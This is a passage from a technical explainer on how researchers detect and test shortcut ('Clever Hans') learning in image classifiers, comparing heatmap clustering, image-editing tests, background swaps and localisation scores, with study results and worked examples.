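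When the researchers ran the same analysis on the raw pictures, the eigenvalues indicated a single group, and the analysis arranged the pictures by colour and scene. The neural network's heatmaps also formed a single group. The four groups therefore reflect how the Fisher vector classifier worked, not just what was in the pictures.

Heatmaps are useful because a classifier can recognise horses more often in pictures with hurdles without relying on the hurdles. Both classifiers did better on these pictures, but the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. Pictures with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network evidently recognised horses more easily from that view.

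The more surprising result came from the network that had looked sound on horses. The researchers had already checked its heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and noticed nothing wrong with "aeroplane". SpRAy found unusually large eigengaps for that class, and a small group of heatmaps with high importance along the top and bottom edges of the picture.

The network needs square input, so the software had added those edges by repeating each photograph's outermost pixels. For an aeroplane in flight, this usually produces smooth blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence for "aeroplane".

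To check this, the researchers filled the strips in other ways. On aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score. Random noise lowered it most, and plain sky blue lowered it much less. On other pictures, strips of a suitable plain colour raised the "aeroplane" score. The effect was stronger for the roughly 3,800 landscape pictures, which had strips above and below, than for the roughly 900 portrait ones, which had strips at the sides, as one would expect if the network had learned the cue from skies.

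The network did not depend mainly on the strips. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the importance outside and inside the bounding boxes and found that the network depended little on context for "aeroplane". A localisation score averaged over the class would therefore have looked reassuring. The three-score rule might have flagged some pictures in the small group, but only those where the strips outweighed the aeroplane in the heatmap.

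### From 20 classes to 1,000

Reading eigenvalues by hand is feasible for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) added a score that ranks classes by how cleanly their heatmaps separate into groups, so a reviewer can start with the highest-ranked classes. To compute the score, the method divides a class's heatmaps into groups in several ways, compares the distance between groups with the spread inside them for each division, and averages the results.

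The researchers tested the ranking by inspecting the 20 highest-ranked classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones. Within the top 20, a higher score was a good indicator of a suspicious cue. Among the other classes the ranking was little better than chance, and even low-scoring classes sometimes contained such a cue. The researchers used their own judgement of what belonged to each class as the correct answer.

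Many of the cues are easy to recognise once the heatmaps are side by side. Some "laptop" pictures show the same computer-drawn lid with different designs printed on it. A group of "mountain bike" pictures has a grey border and a watermark. One group of "swimming trunks" pictures shows bare male torsos.

To test whether such cues mattered, Anders and colleagues added them to training pictures of other classes and continued training, so that a cue no longer indicated one class. They compared this corrected network with one that had the same extra training on unmodified pictures. Both were VGG-16 networks classifying 100 ImageNet classes. The table shows the results when they pasted the cue into every validation picture.

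| Class | Cue | Result with the cue in every picture |
|---|---|---|
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre | Corrected network clearly more accurate |
| Jigsaw puzzle | Pattern of interlocking pieces | Uncorrected network collapsed; corrected one reached about 50% |
| Stole | Mannequin head | Corrected network slightly more accurate |
| Garbage truck | Watermark in the bottom left corner | Little effect on either network |

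On the original pictures, the correction did not visibly reduce accuracy.

The garbage truck result counts against treating a group of heatmaps as proof. The watermark formed a distinct group and had high importance, yet pasting it onto all the images hardly changed the accuracy. It may still have helped the classifier recognise some garbage trucks, because a cue can support a correct answer without being strong enough to make the classifier label a dog as a truck. The jigsaw effect is large, but it is debatable whether the cue is a shortcut, since interlocking pieces are what make a picture look like a jigsaw puzzle.

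The researchers also tried a correction that needs no retraining. It finds the direction that corresponds to the cue in the network's internal activations, then removes each picture's variation along that direction. For the mannequin head, they first pushed all pictures towards the cue. The average score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, while the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. The correction brought them back to 0.87 and 0.11. This test is partly circular, because it used the same direction to add and remove the cue. Heatmaps supported the result for the mannequin head, but for some other cues the correction also removed legitimate evidence.

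People still had to judge the groups. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct of the 32 groups contained good pictures of swimming trunks, and the group of torsos, which revealed the shortcut, came third. A program that automatically reported the most distinct group would have raised a false alarm and missed the shortcut.

A test with planted cues shows the same two errors. For each of the ten digits, Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of its handwritten examples and trained a separate network. The heatmaps formed clearly separate groups for six digits. For five of these, the network relied heavily on the colour, but for the sixth, the digit 1, colouring the test images affected its answers relatively little. For the digit 8, the network often gave the wrong answer on coloured images, but the heatmaps did not separate.

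### Models trained without task labels

SpRAy starts from the pictures of one class, but many classifiers now use a network that somebody else trained without labels for the task. Kauffmann and colleagues looked for shortcuts in such networks with BiLRP, a method that divides the similarity a network assigns to two pictures among pairs of regions, one from each picture. It doesn't need a bounding box or a particular classification task.

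The researchers traced the COVID-19 classifier's false positives to its underlying network in this way. Two X-rays of COVID patients counted as similar largely because both had writing on them. On pictures of fish, the three general-purpose networks they examined responded to the people holding the fish and hardly to the fish. When they kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for the classifier built on SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for the one built on Barlow Twins, two of these networks. A network trained with labels was generally more stable.

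The researchers attribute the focus on people to the training method. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same picture, and a person in the middle is enough to match them. CLIP learns to match pictures with text, so it benefits from using faces and writing. If this is right, one flaw in a shared network can affect many classifiers built on it, and finding the flaw there once would avoid many separate reviews.

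They also found a shortcut that isn't tied to one place in the picture. A simple detector of manufacturing defects compared each new picture, pixel by pixel, with pictures of defect-free products. Its heatmaps mostly covered the real defects, with some importance spread over the background. A second explanation, which divided the score by fineness of detail, showed that the importance in the background came from very fine detail. When the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures, which smooths such detail away, the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%.

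Explaining pairs does not by itself show how common a strategy is, because somebody has to choose which of the enormous number of possible pairs to examine. The drops in accuracy are the evidence that the chosen examples reflected a wider problem.

### When few pictures break the pattern

In 2026, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on the harder task of identifying which individual images contained a cue, because most methods for correcting a classifier need those labels. Most of their datasets had 1,000 pictures and a cue that matched the class in nearly all of them. In one, smiling faces had a bold watermark and other faces a faint one, except for ten pictures of each kind.

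This worked well with a simple cue. On artificial pictures of coloured squares, where the cue was the brightness of the background, the groups captured 19 of the 20 exceptions and wrongly included two other pictures. On one version of the smiling faces, the groups captured 13 of 20 exceptions but wrongly included 29 other pictures. On pictures of blond and non-blond people, where the cue was gender, the researchers got no usable groups. Overall, they got usable labels for five of the nine datasets.

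To get even these results, the researchers had to draw group boundaries by hand on maps of the heatmaps, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups. They also tried many settings and knew which cue they were looking for. They point out that someone without that knowledge might not have found the same groups.

Some of the failures revealed cues other than the intended one. In one set of tissue images, SpRAy grouped pictures by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class. In the blond pictures, the groups often followed background colour. These groups were useless for labelling the intended cue, but they might have helped a reviewer who was open to finding others. SpRAy has therefore been better at suggesting that a cue exists than at listing every picture that contains it.

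Poor labels can make a correction harmful. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, the uncorrected network averaged 72.5% accuracy across the four combinations of class and cue. A method that penalises sensitivity to the cue raised this to 79.8% with the true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from SpRAy. Label errors may not be the whole reason, since another correction did slightly better with the SpRAy labels than with the true ones. The most consistent method in the study, best on six of the nine datasets, did not need these labels. It generates altered pictures that change the network's answer, and a judge decides whether the true class has changed too. In these experiments, the judge was a network trained on balanced data instead of a person.

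### Getting a program to name the cue

A reviewer looking at a group still has to work out what its pictures have in common. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) replaces this step with a list of words. Its method, BEE, uses a network such as CLIP that represents pictures and phrases in the same space, so pictures of firemen lie near the word "firemen". BEE adds a simple classifier with one weight vector per class. Each vector starts at the position of its class name, and training then moves it towards whatever helps to predict the class, including shortcuts.

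To see where a vector has gone, BEE compares it with phrases from automatic captions of the training pictures, after a language model has removed phrases that name or describe a class. The score of phrase $c$ for class $k$ is

$$s_{k,c} = w_k \cdot e_c - \min_{k'} (w_{k'} \cdot e_c)$$

where $w_k$ is the class's vector and $e_c$ the phrase's position. A phrase scores highly if it lies close to this class and far from at least one other. BEE sorts the scores and makes its cut where their curve drops furthest below a straight line between its ends.

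One of the phrases for the ImageNet class "fire truck" was "firemen". Păduraru and colleagues checked it with 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl, and the network recognised the peafowl in all of them. When they asked the image generator for firemen and a peafowl, the network recognised the peafowl in 5.3% of the pictures and output "fire truck" for 93.4%. The two sets of pictures differ in more than the firemen, but such a large shift towards one wrong class is strong evidence that firemen make the network more likely to output "fire truck".

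BEE doesn't need bounding boxes or images that the classifier gets wrong. But it can only identify cues that the captions mention, and a caption is unlikely to describe a strip of repeated pixels above an aeroplane. It also lists phrases by class, so finding the individual predictions that relied on firemen is a separate step.

### Time and hidden thresholds

Grouping reduces the work for people but still leaves a lot. If each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes produced five groups and a reviewer spent one minute on each group, a single pass would take about 83 hours. The ranking by Anders and colleagues can shorten this, but reviewers then overlook shortcuts in low-ranked classes. Repeating the analysis with different settings multiplies the time.

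Rare shortcuts are a more basic problem. When each heatmap is linked to its seven nearest neighbours, a group of fewer than eight can't be completely separate, because every member must link to at least one heatmap outside it. A cue that appears in five pictures out of 1,000 will therefore tend to be absorbed into a larger group, however strongly the classifier relies on it. The source tag was easy to find partly because it was so common.

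The number of neighbours and the number of groups thus act as implicit thresholds, whereas the thresholds in the three-score rule are explicit. The choice of layer matters too, because researchers can compute importance for a network's internal features as well as for its pixels. Pixel heatmaps are good at revealing a watermark or border that stays in one place, but the bare torsos separated best at a deeper layer. Delzer and Bender found that the layer affected their results more than any other setting, and that readable heatmaps did not necessarily give good groups.

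### What the reviewer receives

If a reviewer checked the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" predictions with the three-score rule, they would get a list of pictures whose heatmaps miss the horse. The list would mix source tags, hurdles and failures of the explanation method, and the reviewer would have to spot the repetition. SpRAy presents the tags and hurdles in separate groups, along with the pictures in which the classifier used the horse, so the reviewer can also see roughly how common each strategy is.

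One advantage of the list is that it can include a single odd picture, such as the only photograph in which the heatmap gives more weight to a person's motorbike than to the person. Another is that each entry has passed a faithfulness test, which SpRAy lacks. If an explanation method tends to highlight the edges of pictures for reasons unrelated to the classifier, its misleading heatmaps will form a neat group. Lapuschkin and colleagues could rule this out for the aeroplanes only because they changed the padding and measured the classifier's output.

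A reviewer could combine the two methods by running the three-score rule first and grouping only the flagged heatmaps. This would separate the tennis courts from the ski poles and leave far fewer pictures to look at. But it would also discard every picture in which the object has most of the importance and the shortcut only a little, which may well include most of the aeroplanes with blue strips.

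## The case for changing the image and watching the prediction

Saying that a classifier output "horse" because of a source tag also makes a claim about what it would output for the same photograph without the tag. If it would still output "horse" with the same confidence, the tag can hardly have been the reason. Heatmaps, whether single or grouped by similarity, are calculated from the original pictures and don't involve the version without the tag. People who treat reliance as causal therefore hold that only editing the image can establish it.

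The researchers who group heatmaps also edited images when they needed to be sure what the classifier was relying on, as with the padding around the aeroplanes and the watermark on the garbage trucks.

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives a more systematic reason to distrust heatmaps on this point. The researchers trained some networks on X-rays of hands in which a hospital tag marked one age group, and compared them with networks that did not rely on the tag. They gave both kinds tagged X-rays and compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Across four explanation methods, average similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for the networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for those that did not. A reviewer with only the heatmaps could easily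 conclude that a network relied on the tag when it did not.

Editing also requires access only to the classifier's output, not its internal workings, and the tester doesn't have to choose an explanation method.

### Four tests

There are four basic ways to test a suspected cue.

| Test | Result that suggests reliance | What the opposite result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue from a picture of the class | Confidence in the class falls, so this prediction needed the cue | The rest of the picture was enough |
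| Add the cue to a picture of another class | The output switches to the cue's class, so the cue can outweigh the object | The cue is too weak to outweigh that object, but may still support correct answers |
| Keep the object and swap the background | The output changes, so something in the background matters | The object is enough on both backgrounds |
| Show the cue alone | The classifier outputs the class, so the cue is sufficient without the object | The classifier needs something else as well |

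Only the first and third tests start from a prediction the classifier has already made on a picture of the class. Adding a cue to other pictures shows how the cue can affect predictions, which is evidence about the classifier's general behaviour. The source tag produced the suspicious result in both the removal and the addition tests.

Testing a model on the cue alone gives the weakest evidence that it relies on the cue, because the model may also be accurate without it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a network on pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. The network was accurate when shown only the backgrounds, and also when shown only the animals.

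### The spurious score

Adebayo and colleagues turned the addition test into a number for the whole classifier. Their spurious score is the probability that adding a cue turns a prediction of some other class into the class that the cue goes with. For a cue $c$ and its class $j$,

$$SC_{c,j} = P\big(\arg\max f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; \arg\max f(x) \neq j\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of class scores for a picture $x$ without the cue, and $x + c$ is the same picture with the cue added.

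Suppose a tester has 230 pictures without a source tag. The classifier outputs "horse" for 30 of them, and the tester sets these aside because they cannot switch to "horse". The tester pastes the tag into the other 200, and the classifier now outputs "horse" for 170. The spurious score is 170/200 = 0.85. With 200 pictures, the margin of error is about ±0.05.

Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if it scores above 0.85 for one of their cues, and normal if it scores below 0.1 for all cues and classes. The invented classifier scores exactly 0.85, so one more changed prediction would make it count as spurious. These cut-offs suit an experiment that needs clear cases, but for someone about to use a classifier, a score of 0.4 would already be alarming, because the tag would be changing two in five predictions.

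The score counts only changes in the top class. If the tag raises "horse" from 0.05 to 0.45 while "car" stays at 0.50, the picture counts as unaffected.

### Swapping the background

Backgrounds are convenient to change because the tester can replace everything around the object without first deciding which part of the background matters. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test pictures per class. They cut out the objects and made two test sets, one with backgrounds from other pictures of the same class and one with backgrounds from pictures of a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two sets.

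The same-class set controls for the damage done by cutting and pasting itself. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on images from the nine classes.

| Training | Original pictures | Same-class background | Random-class background | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Nine classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

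Both networks lost about 20 points when random backgrounds replaced the original ones. But the first network lost 13.9 of those points even when the new background was of the right class, so most of its drop came from rough edges and other effects of the editing. Without this second comparison, the two networks would seem to depend equally on the background.

Across all the networks in the study, the gap ranged from 6 to 14 points for those trained on ImageNet and from 12.6 to 22 points for those trained on the nine classes. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, the gap vanished, which supports the idea that the gap measures what a network learned from backgrounds. However, this network classified only 73% of the original pictures correctly, compared with 86% for one trained on the same number of ordinary pictures.

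An average gap can hide much worse cases. For 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the network output the background's class. One insect background did this to about half of all the objects that weren't insects. These figures describe the worst backgrounds in a large collection, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary photograph would cause this error.

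Adding noise can disturb the background without cutting anything out of the image. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, 2022) reported cases in which accurate networks lost more accuracy from noise on the background than from noise on the object, although on average noise on the object did more harm.

More recent networks still depend on backgrounds. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including transformers and CLIP, on objects from 918 ImageNet classes pasted into 1,137 scenes. They ranked the backgrounds by how unlike the object's class they were, using the average similarity between classes in ten trained classifiers. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower on the least similar backgrounds than on the most similar, and it fell in every model.

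The decline remained when the researchers controlled for the object's size and position and, on a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, for visible seams around it. They could not fully separate the effect of an unrelated background from that of one that simply looks wrong with the object. For some backgrounds, accuracy rose as they became less related to the object. This happened more often with scenes of human surroundings, while accuracy mostly fell with nature scenes. Testing only a few backgrounds could therefore give a misleading answer.

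### Alzheimer's scans with the skull removed

Another way to intervene is to alter all the pictures and retrain the classifier. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) did this with 990 brain scans from 159 Alzheimer's patients and 990 from 201 people without the disease, matched by age and sex.

The researchers varied skull-stripping and binarisation. Skull-stripping is a common preparation step that uses software to delete everything outside the brain. Binarisation turns every point of the scan black or white, depending on whether its brightness exceeds a threshold, which removes the texture of the tissue but keeps its shape. The researchers used the ordinary grey scan and three binarisation thresholds, each with and without skull-stripping, which made eight versions. They trained the same small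 network up to 30 times on each version, with different data splits and starting weights. The table shows average accuracy, with thresholds given as percentages of the typical brightness of white matter.

| | Grey scan | Threshold 13.75% | Threshold 27.5% | Threshold 41.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 71.1% | 62.5% | 72.7% | 78.0% |
| Skull-stripped | 81.6% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 81.6% |

Once the skull was removed, deleting the texture made little difference. Tests on the individual training runs found few significant differences between the grey and the black-and-white versions. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on the shape of the brain, especially the outline that skull-stripping creates, and they call this a Clever Hans effect.

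The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's shape contains real evidence of the disease as well as any traces of the skull-stripping software. The researchers chose the thresholds to preserve the pattern of shrinkage. Accuracy on whole-head scans, which had no skull-stripping, reached 78.0% at the highest threshold, so a network can get most of the accuracy without the software's outline.

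Retraining also tests something different from the four tests. It shows that shape is enough for a network that has nothing else to use, but a network trained on grey scans might still use texture. The evidence against this is that heatmaps from the black-and-white skull-stripped scans correlated with those from the grey ones, though only moderately (0.51 to 0.58).

Other researchers have read the same kind of result in the opposite way. In *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer’s disease detection* (2025), skull-stripping raised accuracy on MRI scans from 78.2% to 82.0%, which the paper attributes to the removal of irrelevant information. But as *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning* (2022) points out, skull-stripping also leaves a new edge around the brain that a network can learn from, and the software may draw that edge differently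 for patients and healthy people. An accuracy figure can't distinguish the two explanations. A better test would be to move the edge outwards by a few millimetres, or redraw it with different software, and see whether the same trained network's diagnosis changes.

### When nobody has guessed the cue

The most common objection to editing images is that the tester has to know what to edit. Zhou and colleagues accept that comparing images with and without a known artefact would be the right check, but argue that nobody can anticipate every artefact in a real dataset. They say this is why people use heatmaps.

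One response is to have a program choose the edit. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, in a loop that also corrects the classifier.

1. Take a training picture and choose a class other than its own.

2. Have the generator change the picture, as little as possible, until the classifier outputs the chosen class.

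3. Show both pictures to a judge, who decides whether the true class has changed.

4. If it has, label the new picture with the chosen class. If it has not, the classifier has responded to something irrelevant, and the new picture keeps the original label.

5. Add the new pictures to the training set, retrain the classifier and repeat.

Suppose a classifier meant to detect smiles has learned to use a copyright tag. The generator may only need to fade the tag to change the prediction from "smiling" to "not smiling". Even without knowing about the tag beforehand, the judge sees the same smile in both pictures and rejects the change. Comparing the two pictures reveals the shortcut, and the relabelled picture helps to remove it from the classifier.

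The researchers tested the method on five datasets, four of which had 1,000 pictures and a cue that closely matched the class. The figures below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue so that pictures with a misleading cue count as much as the rest.

| Task | Misleading cue | Uncorrected | Best other method | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
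| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Follicle type | Follicle size | 65.9 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

The follicle result is particularly useful for the argument about localisation because a heatmap on the follicle would look sound both before and after the correction. Growing follicles are usually larger, but their defining feature is an extra layer of cells. Before the correction, the generator changed the classifier's answer by altering the follicle's size, and afterwards it did so by altering the cells.

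The researchers gave the other methods an advantage by supplying correct labels for the cue where those methods needed them. But the new method also had privileged information, because in most experiments the judge was another network, trained on data without the misleading correlation, which a real user would not have. A human judge also improved the classifier, though the researchers tested this only on the squares. When the judge answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the benefit came from the judgements and not just from having more pictures.

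The results depended heavily on the generator. Two of the three alternative generators produced no improvement on the squares, and none of the three did better than the uncorrected 55.3% on the cancer images. Bender and colleagues say that some generators tend to change features that cover few pixels, while others fail to converge or keep producing similar edits. If a generator never alters the background, its user may wrongly conclude that the background doesn't affect the prediction.

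Generators can also introduce correlations from their own training. Xiao and colleagues filled the holes left by removed objects with tiled strips of the background, because a generator might have learned that a gap in a flower usually contains an insect. Bersch and colleagues used a generator, but a person supervised each removal because automatic filling often left traces of the object or implausible structures.

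### Cues that can replace each other

A removal test can also miss a classifier's reliance on a cue. Suppose a classifier outputs "horse" with a confidence of 0.95 if a picture contains either a source tag or a hurdle, and 0.10 if it contains neither. In a picture with both, removing only the tag or only the hurdle leaves the confidence at 0.95, so neither cue appears to matter, although removing both would lower it to 0.10. Zhou and colleagues raise this problem against tests that remove features one after another.

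The remedy is to remove cues in combination, but five suspected cues have 31 possible combinations. Adding the tag to a picture of a car would be quicker here, since it would reveal the classifier's reliance on the tag regardless of the hurdle.

A classifier may learn to recognise horses by both the animal and the tag. It will then still output "horse" when the tag is removed, and may output "horse" for a car when the tag is added. In this case the original prediction doesn't depend on the tag, but the classifier's use of the tag in other images is still dangerous.

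### A second stage for the three-score rule

Editing images and the three-score rule can make up for each other's weaknesses. The rule picks out a short list of images and highlights a region in each, so the tester doesn't have to guess where to look. Editing that region then shows whether it affects the prediction.

Szandała and Maciejewski (2021), in *Automated Method for Evaluating Neural Network's Attention Focus*, tried a simpler version with a VGG-11 network and about 50 pictures of each ImageNet class. For each class, they measured how much of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside a box an object detector had drawn. The black-and-gold garden spider stood out with only 11%, because the heatmaps covered the web. They then pasted a deer's head onto a spider's web, and the network classified the image as the spider.

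This was a single picture, but it shows why one test is not always enough. The network recognised the web correctly when it was alone, so a test that showed only the cue would have missed the mistake, which appeared only when something was on the web.

The first stage also flagged classes such as "valley" and "seashore", where less than 8% of the heatmap fell inside the box. These were false alarms, because the surroundings are what the network should recognise in these classes. In one valley image, the detector had drawn its box around a person.

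When the three-score rule flags a picture, the tester would replace the highlighted region, separately replace an equally large region elsewhere, and compare how much each edit changes the prediction. With the invented counts from the first section, this second stage, if perfect, would remove the 30 false alarms and raise precision from 67% to 100%. Recall would stay at 60%, because the tester edits only flagged pictures. Editing a random sample of the unflagged pictures would give an estimate of how many cases the rule misses.

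### Labels for measuring the rule

Edits could also provide the labels needed to measure the rule's errors. Researchers would plant a cue in the training pictures of one class, confirm with the spurious score that the network had learned it, and then run the network on each test picture with and without the cue. If the predicted class changes, the prediction with the cue counts as a Clever Hans prediction. The version without the cue is the original photograph, so no removed region has to be filled in.

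Zhou and colleagues offer a way to be more certain that a network depends on the planted cue. They took pictures of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the birds gave no information about the label. They then altered the pictures that had one of the new labels, for example by adding a watermark. A network that uses only the birds should be right about half the time. Of 100 networks trained this way, 70 reached more than 95% accuracy, which they could not plausibly have done without using the alteration. The setup is artificial, because an ordinary network can use the object as well.

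Labels from single pictures also need a cut-off. If removing the cue lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.60, the prediction relied partly on the cue, and the researchers have to decide whether to count it as a Clever Hans prediction. The rule's measured recall will depend on that decision. If the cue was not planted, such as the court around a tennis racket, there is no original photograph without it. The researchers have to edit it out, and the label's accuracy depends on how well they do so.

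## Does a heatmap outside the object show that the classifier used the wrong evidence?

A localisation score compares the heatmap with a person's outline of the object, but does not test what the classifier would do without the object. The three-score rule treats a heatmap that misses the object as a sign that the classifier used something else, so it can raise a false alarm when the prediction is sound. It can also miss a prediction that relies on a shortcut if the heatmap covers the object.

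### The outside-inside relevance ratio

In the 2016 study of PASCAL VOC, Lapuschkin and colleagues measured how much each classifier used an object's surroundings. Their outside-inside relevance ratio divides the average importance of the pixels outside the bounding box by the average importance of those inside:

$$\mu = \frac{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{q \in P_{\text{out}}} R_q}{\frac{1}{|P_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{p \in P_{\text{in}}} R_p}$$

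Here $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$ are the sets of pixels outside and inside the box, and $R_p$ is the importance of pixel $p$. A ratio of 0 means that all the importance is inside the box, and a ratio of 1 means that pixels outside are on average as important as pixels inside.

Suppose a picture has 100 cells and the box covers 20 of them. If the 20 cells inside the box have a total importance of 60 and the 80 outside have a total of 40, the average importance per cell is 3 inside and 0.5 outside, so the ratio of outside to inside is 0.5/3 ≈ 0.17.

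The table gives the ratios for some of the 20 classes.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Dining table | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The Fisher vector classifier used more context than the network on average, especially for boats and aeroplanes, where water and sky are strong hints. The network used more context in 8 of the 20 classes.

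The Fisher vector classifier relied on a source tag to recognise horses, yet its ratio for that class, 0.40, is slightly below its average across classes. Someone looking for shortcuts from the highest ratio down would have checked seven other classes first. The network's ratio for aeroplanes, 0.09, is the lowest in the study, although the network had learned to use strips of repeated sky for that class.

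One reason is that only about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag. Another is that the ratio averages over the whole background. In the invented example, the ratio would be 0.17 even if all 40 units of outside importance were in a single cell on a source tag. That cell would be far more important than the average cell on the horse, but averaging it with the other 79 background cells would keep the ratio low.

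### How object size changes the score

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, replaced the ratio because it can break down at extreme box sizes. If the box fills the picture, for example, there are no outside pixels to average. They used the share of positive importance that lies inside the box, along with a version that adjusts for the size of the box:

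$$\text{share} = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \text{weighted share} = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}} \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}}$$

$R_{\text{in}}$ and $R_{\text{tot}}$ are the importance inside the box and in the whole picture, and $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the picture. The next table shows all three scores for invented pictures of 100 cells.

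| Heatmap | Size of box | Share | Outside-inside ratio | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of importance in the box | 5 cells | 0.60 | 0.04 | 12 |
| 60% of importance in the box | 20 cells | 0.60 | 0.17 | 3 |
| 60% of importance in the box | 60 cells | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Equal importance everywhere | 5 cells | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Equal importance everywhere | 20 cells | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1 |

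In the first three rows, the share stays the same while the ratio rises from 0.04 to 1. The ratio would make the first row look excellent, even though 40% of the importance could be on a source tag. In the last two rows, the share is the misleading score. A heatmap with equal importance everywhere singles out no evidence. Its ratio is 1 whatever the size of the box, but its share equals the fraction of the picture that the box covers.

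IoSR, the rule's second localisation score, depends on object size in much the same way as the share, so a fixed threshold tends to flag small objects. With a threshold of 0.3, the rule would usually pass a horse that fills 60% of the picture, even if the heatmap were random. It would flag a ball that fills 2% of the picture even if the ball took up 20% of the salient region, ten times what chance would produce.

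A few pixels with extreme values can also determine the share. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) rejected this score because such pixels dominated the sum and made plain gradient maps come out best for ResNet-50. The paper counts pixels instead. If the box contains $n$ pixels, the paper takes the $n$ most important pixels in the picture and reports the fraction that lie inside the box.

The choice of score can change which explanation method looks better. In *READ* (2026), a study of video models, one method's highest importance value fell on the annotated hand or object more often, while another method placed a larger share of the total importance there.

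### Sound predictions with badly placed heatmaps

Some evidence supports the assumption that a good classifier uses the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested one network on ImageNet and another on PASCAL VOC. They covered either the box around the object or everything outside it with average colours, and measured how far the score for the correct class fell. The score consistently fell further when they covered the object than when they covered its surroundings. The difference was clearest for small objects, even though covering a small object changes much less of the picture.

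On average, then, these networks relied mainly on the object, so a heatmap outside it needs an explanation. A shortcut is one of several possible explanations.

A heatmap outside the object may correctly show that the classifier used context, and the task may allow that. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object to localisation tests on photographs for this reason, citing earlier findings that good classifiers fail to recognise a cow on a beach and report a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. Whether such context is a shortcut depends on the task, as with rails under a train. In the PASCAL results, chairs, sofas and dining tables had fairly high ratios for both classifiers. Furniture tends to appear with other furniture, and a ratio of 0.6 can't tell us whether a classifier should be allowed to use that.

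The annotated outline may leave out part of the evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues got higher ratios on ImageNet than on PASCAL VOC, and when they looked at the pictures, they found that many ImageNet boxes covered much less of the object.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error. It examined the heatmaps of a classifier that separates genuine product photographs from AI-generated ones, using 368 photographs edited by AI tools. The annotation marked the one region that the tool was supposed to change in each photograph. Compared with the original pixels, the median picture had 17.5% of its changed area outside the annotation. The median was 34.5% for one generator, but 1.14% and 0.19% for two others. In 37 pictures, more of the change was outside the annotation than inside, so a heatmap that correctly marked every altered pixel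 would have scored badly.

**Resolution.** A heatmap can be too coarse for the object. Suppose an object is exactly the size of one Grad-CAM cell but lies across the corner where four cells meet. Even if the heatmap highlights only those four cells, the salient region is four times as large as the object, and IoSR is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.3, the rule would flag this picture however closely the network had looked at the object. (Smoothing the enlarged heatmap would change the number somewhat.)

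**The explanation method.** Integrated gradients needs the user to choose a reference image. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) changed only the reference image and kept the classifier, pictures and method the same. The table shows the average share of importance inside the annotated area on brain scans.

| Reference image | Share inside the annotation |
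|---|---|
| Black | 0.35 |
| White | 0.16 |
| Blurred copy of the scan | 0.19 |
| Generated healthy version of the scan | 0.40 |

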